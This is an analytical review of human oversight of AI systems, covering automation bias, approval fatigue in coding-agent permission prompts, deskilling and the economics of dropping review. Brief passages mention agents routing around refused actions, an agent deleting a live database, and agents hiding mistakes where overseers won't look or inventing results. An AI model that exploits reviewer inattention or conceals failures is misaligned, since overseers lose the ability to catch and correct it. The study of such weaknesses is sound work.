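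The framework separates the task from its oversight. In a hospital, the task layer might consist of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the doctors who use it, and the rules they work under. The oversight layer has its own people, tools and rules, and might include a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses. She monitors the task, assesses the risk, decides whether to intervene, and checks the effect of any intervention she makes. Oversight often needs several layers. Someone corrects individual outputs in real time, a developer looks for trends across many cases and retrains the model, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. These layers help address harms like the AI secretary's, which only show up in the aggregate, although some students will already have gone without a meeting by the time the pattern is visible.

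Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of picking out a faint signal from noise. They ask whether the overseer has the right information, whether she can notice it, and whether she interprets it correctly. These questions divide what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access into three parts. The yearly tax return might be missing from the engineer's screen, or it might be in the fourteenth line of a log that she skims, or she might read that line and mistake it for a leftover from an old system. Connecting the agent to the finance team's records solves the first problem but does little to help her notice the return or interpret it correctly.

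They ask two questions about intervention. The first is whether the overseer is able to act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so. The second is whether a suitable intervention is available and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. This second question covers the argument's fifth premise, which a test of the overseer alone would leave out.

They also distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is a handover, where a person takes over once the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is error detection, where she has to spot bad outputs herself. The most demanding is synergy, where she corrects the system's errors and leaves its good outputs unchanged, so the two do better together than either would alone. An engineer at an approval gate is attempting at least error detection.

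### An illustration with numbers

An invented example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 0.1%, or 10, are harmful. On average, a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.9 lets one harmful action through, while a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.15 lets through 8.5. The two rates stand for a good reviewer and a bad one, and the rates of real reviewers have to be measured.

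Now suppose that the reviewer also mistakenly blocks 3% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 300. Even the good reviewer's nine correct refusals are then only about 3% of all her refusals, because harmful actions are so rare. For at least half of her refusals to be correct, she could block no more than 0.09% of harmless actions.

Whether all this is worthwhile depends on costs. Write *p* for the share of actions that are harmful, *c* for the catch rate, *f* for the share of harmless actions she blocks, *H* for the average harm, *C* for the cost of a mistaken refusal and *R* for the cost of one review. The check pays for itself if

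*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C* + *R*.

The left side is the harm she prevents per action, and the right side is what she costs. If a mistaken refusal costs €100 and each review takes €0.50 of her time, the results are as follows.

| Catch rate | Harmful actions let through, of 10 | Share of refusals that are justified | Average harm above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.9% | €3,900 |
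| 0.66 | 3.4 | 2.1% | €5,300 |
| 0.15 | 8.5 | 0.5% | €23,300 |

Even where the worst of these reviewers pays for herself, she lets most of the harm happen.

The middle row comes from the four requirements. If each holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, and the engineer blocks a harmful action exactly when all four hold, her catch rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. She therefore misses about a third of harmful actions, even though each requirement usually holds.

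Independence is a strong assumption, though. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. If the conditions tend to fail together, there are fewer occasions when any of them fails, so the catch rate is higher. With each of the four conditions holding nine times in ten, the catch rate could be anywhere between 0.6, if no two ever fail together, and 0.9, if they always do. The independent case is close to the bottom of that range.

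The effect is reversed for a second reviewer, who adds no protection if she misses the same harmful actions as the first. If either reviewer can block an action, each has a catch rate of 0.66, and their errors are independent, both miss a harmful action about 12% of the time, so about 1.2 of the 10 get through. If they always miss the same ones, 3.4 get through, the same as with one reviewer.

Two engineers who look at the same screen will probably fall somewhere in between. If one harmful request in ten lacks the information that would reveal the harm, and the engineers' other three conditions fail independently, about 1.7 harmful requests in ten get through. Adding more engineers cannot bring this below one in ten, because none of them can see what the request leaves out. Someone from finance who checked the request against her own records would do more good than a third engineer.

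A second reviewer also makes mistakes. If the two wrongly block harmless actions independently, together they block nearly 6% of them, or about 590. Each may also check less carefully because the other is there. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. If sharing the job lowered each engineer's catch rate from 66% to 40%, the pair would catch 64% of harmful actions, slightly less than one engineer working alone.

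### How much the human contributes

These numbers all depend on the assumption that the person can only approve or refuse. Chiodo and colleagues think the debate on effective oversight includes too little discussion of how the software uses the person, and they offer a formal way to describe that use.

Chiodo and colleagues borrow the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, which studies what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that sometimes pauses, asks an outside source called the oracle a question, and continues with the answer. They treat the human as the oracle. They assume only that the developer can't predict the human's answers and has to build the program to handle whatever they are. The answers don't have to be right, or even consistent.

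Whether a human check reduces harm depends on how often the program asks the human a real query. Roughly, a query is real if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. If the program discards the human's answer, or reaches the same result by another path, the query isn't real. The power to stop the program doesn't count either, because stopping produces no result. Whether a query is real can depend on the rest of the computation. For example, if a program is guessing the sum of two unknown whole numbers, learning that the first is even doesn't rule out any sum by itself, but also learning whether the second is even settles whether the sum is odd or even.

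This gives three main kinds of set-up. In trivial monitoring, there are no real queries, and the person can only let the program run or halt it. In an endpoint action, there is exactly one query, after which the program stops and the person's answer is the result. In an involved interaction, there are several queries, perhaps with no preset limit. A route planner could work in any of these ways. It could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. It could also ask when she needs to arrive and what she has to carry, basing each question on her earlier answers, and eventually suggest the train.

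The last two kinds correspond to what mathematicians call many-one and Turing reductions. In a many-one reduction, a program solves a problem by asking the oracle once, at the end. In a Turing reduction, it can ask as often as it likes. The second method can solve every problem the first can, and some that the first cannot. Chiodo and colleagues infer that, with the same person, an involved interaction can solve the most problems, and they recommend it where possible. They add that each question shows the person something about what the program is doing, which breaks one large black box into several smaller ones.

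Chiodo and colleagues' classification would count the server agent's approval gate as trivial monitoring, the lowest grade, because the engineer can stop the deletion but can't change anything else. Baum and Laux would put her in the loop, since nothing happens without her consent. The schemes differ because Chiodo and colleagues measure how much she shapes the result, though they acknowledge that being able to stop a program can be crucial for safety. A reliable veto does more to prevent an irreversible deletion than a long conversation does, but a conversation might have given her a reason to use the veto. If the agent had asked at step 95 whether anybody used the database less than once a quarter, she might have checked with the finance team.

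The formal grade also doesn't measure how well a person answers. A person can answer twenty yes-or-no questions but can't manage one choice from a list of about a million options, though the two are nearly equivalent as computations. Narrowing the options can help even when there is only one choice to make. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which software proposes a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the correct one, and a person chooses from the set if it has more than one member. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set.

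A regulator would find it much harder to verify a set-up's grade than to verify that a person is present. Proving that a set-up is an involved interaction requires a deep analysis of how the program works, to show that it always makes more than one real query.

### How set-ups fail

Chiodo and colleagues combine their grades with five categories of failure: in the machine, in the workflow, at the interface between human and machine, in the human, and in outside circumstances such as bad laws or commercial pressure. The categories came from ethics consultations that one of them held with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022. Developers there understood technical failures well but tended to attribute all others to "human error", which they didn't regard as their responsibility. The consultations are a modest empirical basis, although the literature they cite describes many of the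 same failures.

Different set-ups are likely to be vulnerable in different ways. Someone who only monitors is especially prone to tiredness and to trusting the machine too much, and may lack the courage to halt it. An endpoint action depends on a single moment, so an unclear screen can ruin it. An involved interaction gives the person more chances to catch an error, but it can tire them, and a long series of questions may seem to give them influence while barely changing the result.

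Their main example of trivial monitoring is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The driver, an Uber employee, was there to take over if needed but had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision. Its developers hadn't programmed it to recognise jaywalkers, so it spent 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left, but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, since before the software detected the pedestrian, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her.

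The driver did fail, since an attentive driver might well have seen the pedestrian without any warning. But Uber had designed a check that required constant attention from someone with nothing to do, and the warning came too late to help a driver whose attention had lapsed. The driver faced the legal consequences, and Chiodo and colleagues count the law's failure to hold Uber accountable as a further failure of the set-up.

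A human check can become less reliable when harms are rare, as may have happened at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in 2025. AI scanners at the entrance flagged two men carrying guns. Staff were supposed to search everyone flagged, but they never passed a metal detector over either man. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been tired and may have lost faith in scanners that raised so many false alarms. If so, the problem resembles the one in the illustration, where 97% of refusals were mistaken, except that here the machine raised the alarms and the staff stopped believing them.

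Chiodo and colleagues also see a drawback in the set-ups they prefer. The more questions a person answers while a program runs, the easier it is to follow how the program reached its result, but the harder it is to say whose contribution was decisive. If the engineer had answered thirty questions during the night, the company would have a good record of how the agent came to delete the database but no one obvious to blame. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which may be too strong. The company could rerun the agent with one answer changed and see whether it still deleted the database, although an agent built on a language model might behave differently on each run.

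## Why people miss a machine's errors

An engineer may have the time, the authority and the facts to stop a harmful deletion and still approve it. Four mechanisms could explain this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Anchoring is the tendency to give an answer close to the first one seen, whatever its source. Loss of vigilance means the engineer's attention lapses because nothing has gone wrong for a long time. Loss of skill means she can no longer do the task well enough to recognise a mistake, because the machine has been doing it for her.

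Suppose the log for the database the agent labeled unused shows a login by the finance team last spring. With automation bias, the engineer reads the line and assumes the agent has taken it into account. With anchoring, she starts from the agent's label, so the login only persuades her that the database is rarely used. If her vigilance has lapsed, she never reads the line. If she has lost the skill, she reads it but doesn't see why a login in spring matters. These failures need different remedies. Telling her how often the agent is wrong might reduce automation bias, but it wouldn't help if she never read the line.

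### Deference to the machine

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on electronic prescribing in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. The paper also cites figures from Catalonia, where officials disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, software that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Only about one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. That may be a high enough chance to deserve the label, so the Catalan figures don't prove that officials are biased towards agreeing with the software.

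Automation bias is easier to isolate when a machine and a person give nearly the same advice, as in Sele and Chugunova's (2024) experiment, *Putting a human in the loop*. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school pupils had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each pupil. Before each set of five pupils, participants chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The experimenters told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected recommendations that never differed between the sources by more than two percentiles. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became the prediction, while the other 184 could change it first.

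Participants who had to delegate chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting participants adjust its answers raised this share by 7 percentage points, but it also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't just rubber-stamping them. Their changes were slightly smaller when the recommendation came from the algorithm, which is the experiment's evidence of automation bias.

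Participants also corrected the worst recommendations less. They changed 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest, and these changes were smaller (9.6 percentiles on average, against 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed as an "emergency brake". But the participants saw the same nine facts as the model. A recommendation that was very wrong probably concerned a pupil with a misleading profile, and nothing on the screen would have revealed this. The result may therefore have less to do with bias than with the lack of independent information, which an engineer could get by phoning the finance team.

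### The first answer on the screen

Agudo and colleagues tested anchoring by changing when people saw the machine's answer. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants saw the rating before giving their own judgement, and the other half judged first.

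In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged it before seeing the machine's rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. Yet only 25 of the 150 participants accepted that rating when the experimenters asked them to confirm or change it. Participants could also answer "medium", which counted as a mistake because the evidence was clear. People could therefore reject the machine's answer and still choose one too close to it, which distinguishes anchoring from automation bias.

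Judging a case before seeing the machine's rating offered little lasting protection. Once those participants saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. The difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. Participants who judged first were more accurate until they saw the machine's answer, and then they lost their advantage. This later shift looks more like automation bias or an ordinary compromise between two opinions. It can't be anchoring on the first answer, because that answer was their own.

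Other experiments that Agudo and colleagues review are more encouraging. Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its answer did better and followed it less often, although they didn't avoid the bias completely. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then answered again.

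### Physicians and a failing AI

Doctors might do better than members of the public because they have expertise of their own. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. But they had scripted its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third, and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

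The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, and there were only two possible answers, so physicians were right only when they overrode it. They therefore accepted about 42% of its answers in that block. Afterwards, six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 reported this when the experimenters asked directly whether the system had changed.

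Half the physicians, chosen at random, had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that this group would do better, but in the last block its final answers were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The recordings hadn't become harder, because the group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning.

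The physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses had fallen by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth. The researchers tentatively suggest that the physicians may have doubted themselves instead of the machine because they had read that it was 96% accurate.

Deferring to the AI would have been reasonable at first. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time on her own, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. She would then expect the AI to be right and herself wrong in 0.96 × 0.20, or about 19%, of cases, and the reverse in 0.80 × 0.04, or about 3%. So when they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right about six times in seven. Forming her own view first only reveals the disagreement, and she would still have reason to defer because she believes the AI is more accurate.

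A running count of how often she and the AI disagreed might have helped her more than another independent judgement. On the same assumptions, she should disagree with the AI about twice in ten recordings, but in the last block she would disagree about eight times.

The experiment has limits. Every physician completed the blocks in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make it hard to tell what caused the result in the last block. A real malfunction might be slower or more erratic than the one in the experiment. Physicians on a ward would have more information about the patient, but they would also be busier.

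### When almost every request is harmless

The physicians had errors to find in every block, but someone who supervises a reliable machine may wait a long time for one. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) cites vigilance studies going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on the display. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Employers have tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

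Approving many requests in a row can cause approval fatigue, a loss of attention that makes clicking "approve" mechanical. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or deadlines rather than growing trust in the agent.

The AI company Anthropic measured the effect in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers working in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous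 ran, even if the tester approved the command.

Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. A classifier, a model that decides whether to block each action, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). About 17% of testers who met the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who met it after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate did not change.

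The decline suggests that inattention was a large part of the problem, since neither the testers' skill nor the danger of the commands should have changed much within a session. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people at different points. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic, which was explaining why it had made the classifier the default, doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment. Even if the true catch rate were several times higher, many dangerous commands would still get through.

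People did much better in an experiment where unwanted actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. In one version, 34 people had to approve or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. Most let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but about four in five stopped it from publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

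The difference from the coding experiment fits the idea that people lose vigilance when errors are rare, but doesn't prove it. Yan's participants also read plain-language descriptions that named the recipient, the data or the amount of money involved, and they made only 18 decisions. Neither experiment tested the idea directly by varying how often an unwanted action appeared.

If a reviewer's attention runs out, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions to a person with one that refers hundreds. The second guard gives the person more chances to catch a malicious action, but by the three-hundredth request she may approve one without reading it.

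### Commands and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work. So they do object to what the agent proposes, but rarely to individual commands.

The content of the prompts may explain part of this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for approval, finds that most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, which tells the reviewer very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases, the agent's actions went through automatically, for example because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a set-up script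 looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

Reviewing a plan also relies on knowledge the person is likely to have. The engineer knows better than the agent what she wants from the night's work, though the agent may know better what a particular command will do. If the server agent had proposed to "find databases that nobody has read for ninety days, stop their backups and delete them", she might well have asked whether ninety days was long enough. She would also have seen the backup change and the deletion together, rather than the deletion alone at step 212.

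The thirteenfold gap between rejection rates for plans and commands is better evidence of where people engage with the agent's work than of how accurately they judge it. A user may reject a safe plan because she would rather do the work another way, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm. Even the 3% rejection rate for commands could be too high if nearly all the commands are harmless.

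A sensible plan also doesn't guarantee sensible steps. Experienced developers tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents do more than they asked while staying inside the workspace they had allowed. When an action is refused, agents also look for another way to reach the same goal. Something therefore has to compare each step with the plan, and people seem poorly suited to do that hundreds of times a night. A sensible division of work would have people review the plan and a small number of irreversible actions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the servers that a live service runs on).

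Yan found that asking people to set rules in advance backfired. Another 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action one at a time. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

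Some of these participants joined after random assignment had ended, and a single short session may not reflect how people use such rules over months. Still, deciding earlier protects people only if they make a decision. These participants felt about as much in control as the others, so they had no obvious reason to write stricter rules.

### The ironies of automation

People lose skill over months or years, not within a session. Bainbridge was writing about factories, power stations and aircraft, where designers often regarded the operator as unreliable and automated as much of the job as they could. The operator kept the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when something went wrong. One irony is that automation removed the practice the operator needed for those tasks.

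An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions. If she spends years watching a computer do it, she may overshoot and send the process swinging around its target. She will then struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged the controls. She is also slower to recall what she knows about the plant, since people retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often. And she lacks a sense of what the plant has been doing that day. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has only been monitoring is therefore out of practice when an emergency requires more skill than usual.

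A lack of manual skill may not appear at first, because the first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand. The next generation never acquires those skills. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A long run without intervention also makes operators less able to intervene, which complicates the common expectation that companies can gradually withdraw human oversight as their confidence in a system grows.

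Doctors sometimes use an AI tool during colonoscopies that marks possible polyps (growths on the wall of the bowel) on the screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of colonoscopies done without the tool, in which doctors found adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes, such as a different mix of patients, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation.

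A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. In the third phase, their rate did not differ significantly from the first, after adjustment for differences between patients.

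The Norwegian results don't settle the question either. Most of the doctors used the AI for only around a hundred colonoscopies, though some did two or three times as many, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer in the final phase. The estimate for experienced doctors is also compatible with a moderate loss of skill. More importantly, the doctors kept examining the bowel themselves while the software pointed out suspicious areas, whereas Bainbridge's operators had stopped doing the task. An engineer who has let an agent run her databases for two years is more like those operators than the Norwegian doctors.

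### When people improve on the machine

People sometimes improve a system's results, but much depends on what those results are compared with. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. In their experiment, when the AI was 90% accurate, physicians using it were 81% accurate and so failed the first standard. As the AI's accuracy fell, the physicians outperformed it, so they were catching some of its errors. But they now did worse than physicians who hadn't yet seen its answers, which fails the second standard.

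Some of the best results in medicine meet the second standard without testing the first. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which polyp-marking software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. A Swedish mammography trial also found more cancers with AI support. In the colonoscopy trials, the software points to places the doctor might have missed, and she decides whether there is a polyp.

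People and machines do less well together when both attempt the whole problem. In a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4, a large language model, and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians gained almost nothing from a model that outscored them, so doubting a machine too much can be as harmful as doubting it too little.

The people who supervised the simulated assistant stopped more than half of its seven unrequested actions, all of which would otherwise have gone ahead, and let most of the useful work continue. They had their own sense of what a person would want from the assistant, which the assistant lacked. In the coding experiment, by contrast, the testers caught only 6 dangerous commands that the automated classifier had allowed. If either the testers or the classifier could have blocked a command, the combined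 catch rate would have been 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Knowing the machine's error rate may also help. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants learned that a program for predicting reoffending was right only 68% of the time. After seeing the program's prediction, participants changed their own prediction in only a minority of cases. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had in mind an accuracy of 96%, which was no longer true by the time it mattered.

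### Oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues draw on several of these mechanisms to argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Someone who spends her day approving an agent's work gets less practice at doing that work herself, loses track of what the agent is doing, and comes to rely on shortcuts such as judging an explanation by how fluently it reads. As the agent improves, she has fewer reasons to look closely, so she is least prepared for its rare failures.

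The evidence for the whole chain is uneven. Much of the cited research concerns people who use AI to write or study, not people who oversee it, and some of it is developers' own accounts of boredom and inattention. The coding testers' catch rate fell within a session, so a night's sleep might reverse the decline. Loss of skill would be harder to reverse, but the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether it occurs.

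They also describe a feedback loop in which an overseer's inattention affects how the AI is trained. A tired overseer approves an action because the explanation sounds confident. The developer counts her approval as a success and trains the next version of the agent to produce more work of the same kind. That version writes smoother summaries and simpler plans, which are easier to skim, so the next overseer looks even less closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval but want correct work that somebody has checked.

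Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't report a case in which anyone has observed all of it. But the coding experiment shows how bad the training signal could be. Of the 1,053 testers, 910 (86%) approved a clearly dangerous command, and training that treated each approval as an endorsement would have taught the agent the wrong lesson every time. An agent could also learn which failures people tend to miss, and hide its mistakes where it predicts its overseer won't look. The paper cites research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or results.

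Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent acts, and the user must keep track of a long plan as it unfolds. People may also adapt in the wrong way, by reviewing less. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

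### Remedies and their evidence

Mitchell and colleagues list six groups of remedies, some for developers of agents and some for the organisations that use them. The most familiar group, strategic friction, makes the overseer think before she approves. She might have to record her own view first, choose when to see the AI's answer, or say what evidence would change her mind. The carbohydrate experiment supports recording a view first, but the heart-sound and criminal-case experiments found no lasting benefit. People may also dislike the systems that most reduce their over-reliance.

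Another group of measures, decision design, saves reviewers' attention for the choices that need it. Developers can limit what an agent may do without permission, let software check whatever requires no judgement, and present each finished unit of work for review as a whole. The high rejection rate for plans indirectly supports reviewing larger units. Yan's results are evidence against relying on users to write the limits themselves.

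Organisations can also monitor the overseer. If she spends steadily less time on each request while approving just as many, or stops asking for more information when the stakes rise, her attention may be failing. More directly, they can plant known errors and see whether she catches them. The coding experiment was in effect a large test of this kind, and it revealed a weakness that a 97% approval rate alone could not establish.

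However, Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling the engineer afterwards which errors were planted might avoid this. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that people may try to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully. For example, an engineer who knows that her employer times her reviews can leave each request open for thirty seconds while she reads her email.

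Training might include regular work without the AI, practice at recognising its typical errors, and learning to notice one's own fatigue. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites research suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they are also trained in how to use AI. But Sánchez describes a trial in which erroneous advice still misled physicians who had received such training. Training may do more to help people use good advice than reject bad advice. Bainbridge preferred to give operators direct control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, time on a simulator, though operators can't use a simulator to practise for faults that nobody has thought of.

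Breaks, task rotation and shared shifts deal with fatigue. On rotation, Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues that examined how reassigning tasks between person and machine affects monitoring. Frequent breaks are sensible given the half-hour limit on vigilance and the testers' decline after 50 prompts, although the coding experiment didn't test whether a break restores the catch rate.

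The remaining proposals concern the overseer's role. An organisation should choose an overseer with relevant expertise, drop targets that reward quick approval, and avoid appointing anyone who gains from the approval. These proposals rest more on Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight than on experiments. They would rule out the common arrangement in which an agent's user also oversees it.

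Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, and point out that some still work after the overseer's judgement has declined. An engineer who is too tired to read a request properly may also be too tired to realise how tired she is, so ending her shift at a fixed time is safer than relying on her to stop when she feels tired.

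## Speed, cost and the rationing of human judgement

Fixed shifts, breaks, second reviewers and practice without the AI all cost money, and a company that pays for them competes with companies that don't. Some people conclude that competition will eventually remove the human from the loop. They argue that machines keep getting cheaper and faster while an engineer's time does not get cheaper, so review becomes the main cost of each action and companies gain by dropping it.

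### The efficiency gap

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, models this argument simply in an essay on Arbital, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. He calls a system efficient if it does its tasks as cheaply and as well as any other system people could build with available technology, and he measures efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task. He calls a system safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want, and he measures safety by the share of its output that goes to them. An approval gate may raise safety, but it lowers efficiency. The efficiency gap is how much more cheaply or quickly the system would do the same work without its safeguards, including human review.

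The gap can widen even if the reviewer works as fast as ever. Suppose the machine's work on one action costs €1 and the engineer's review costs €0.50. The reviewed system then costs 1.5 times as much as the unreviewed one. If the machine's cost falls to €0.05 and the review still costs €0.50, the reviewed system costs 11 times as much. Christiano concludes that, in the long run, efficient systems must need almost no human labour.

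The effect of a productivity gap compounds because people can reinvest what they save. Christiano estimates that if unsafe systems were ten times as productive, the proportional influence of those who used them would grow by a factor of 30 to 1,000 per decade. The lower figure compares the tenfold boost with average economic growth, and the higher one with returns on capital. He doesn't show the calculation, but the following reconstruction fits his figures. If the economy grows by 4% a year and the boost turns this into 40%, ten years of growth give 1.4^10, or about 29. If capital earns 10% a year and the boost turns this into 100%, the result is 2^10, or 1,024.

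On this reconstruction, the figures leave out the growth of everyone else's resources. Dividing them by that growth gives the change in relative influence, and the same method works for a gap of 10%.

| Advantage of the unsafe system | Its yearly growth, and everyone else's | Change in relative influence after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% and 4% | 1.04 times |
| 10% | 11% and 10% | 1.09 times |
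| Tenfold | 40% and 4% | 20 times |
| Tenfold | 100% and 10% | 395 times |

After a decade, people who began with 0.1% of the world's resources would have 28% in the last case and about 2% in the case above it. With a 10% advantage, they would still have about 0.1%.

Christiano is fairly hopeful that society could cope if unsafe AI systems were only 10% more efficient than safe ones, but he doubts that it could if they were ten times as efficient. Mild pressures might be enough to offset a small gap, such as engineers' general preference for projects they think are good for people, which would make safe systems slightly better and unsafe ones slightly harder to build. He would be surprised if international agreements could hold back systems many times more efficient. He therefore sees more value in raising safe systems from 10% to 90% of the best available efficiency than from 1% to 10%,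 and he doesn't think they need to reach 100%.

The calculation assumes that cheaper work leads to proportionally faster growth, which seems doubtful for most companies. A company that runs its servers at a tenth of the cost still has to find customers and pay rent. Christiano warns against relying on conclusions that are very sensitive to his model. The gain from dropping review also depends on who suffers the harm. A company has much more reason to keep the engineer if the server agent could delete the company's own tax records than if the damage would fall on others.

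David Krueger argues in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023) that a developer keeps the profit from a system but shares the risk of a catastrophe with everyone. He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. He wants to say that he wouldn't use it, but he expects that if such systems existed, enough people would use them that everyone would probably die quickly.

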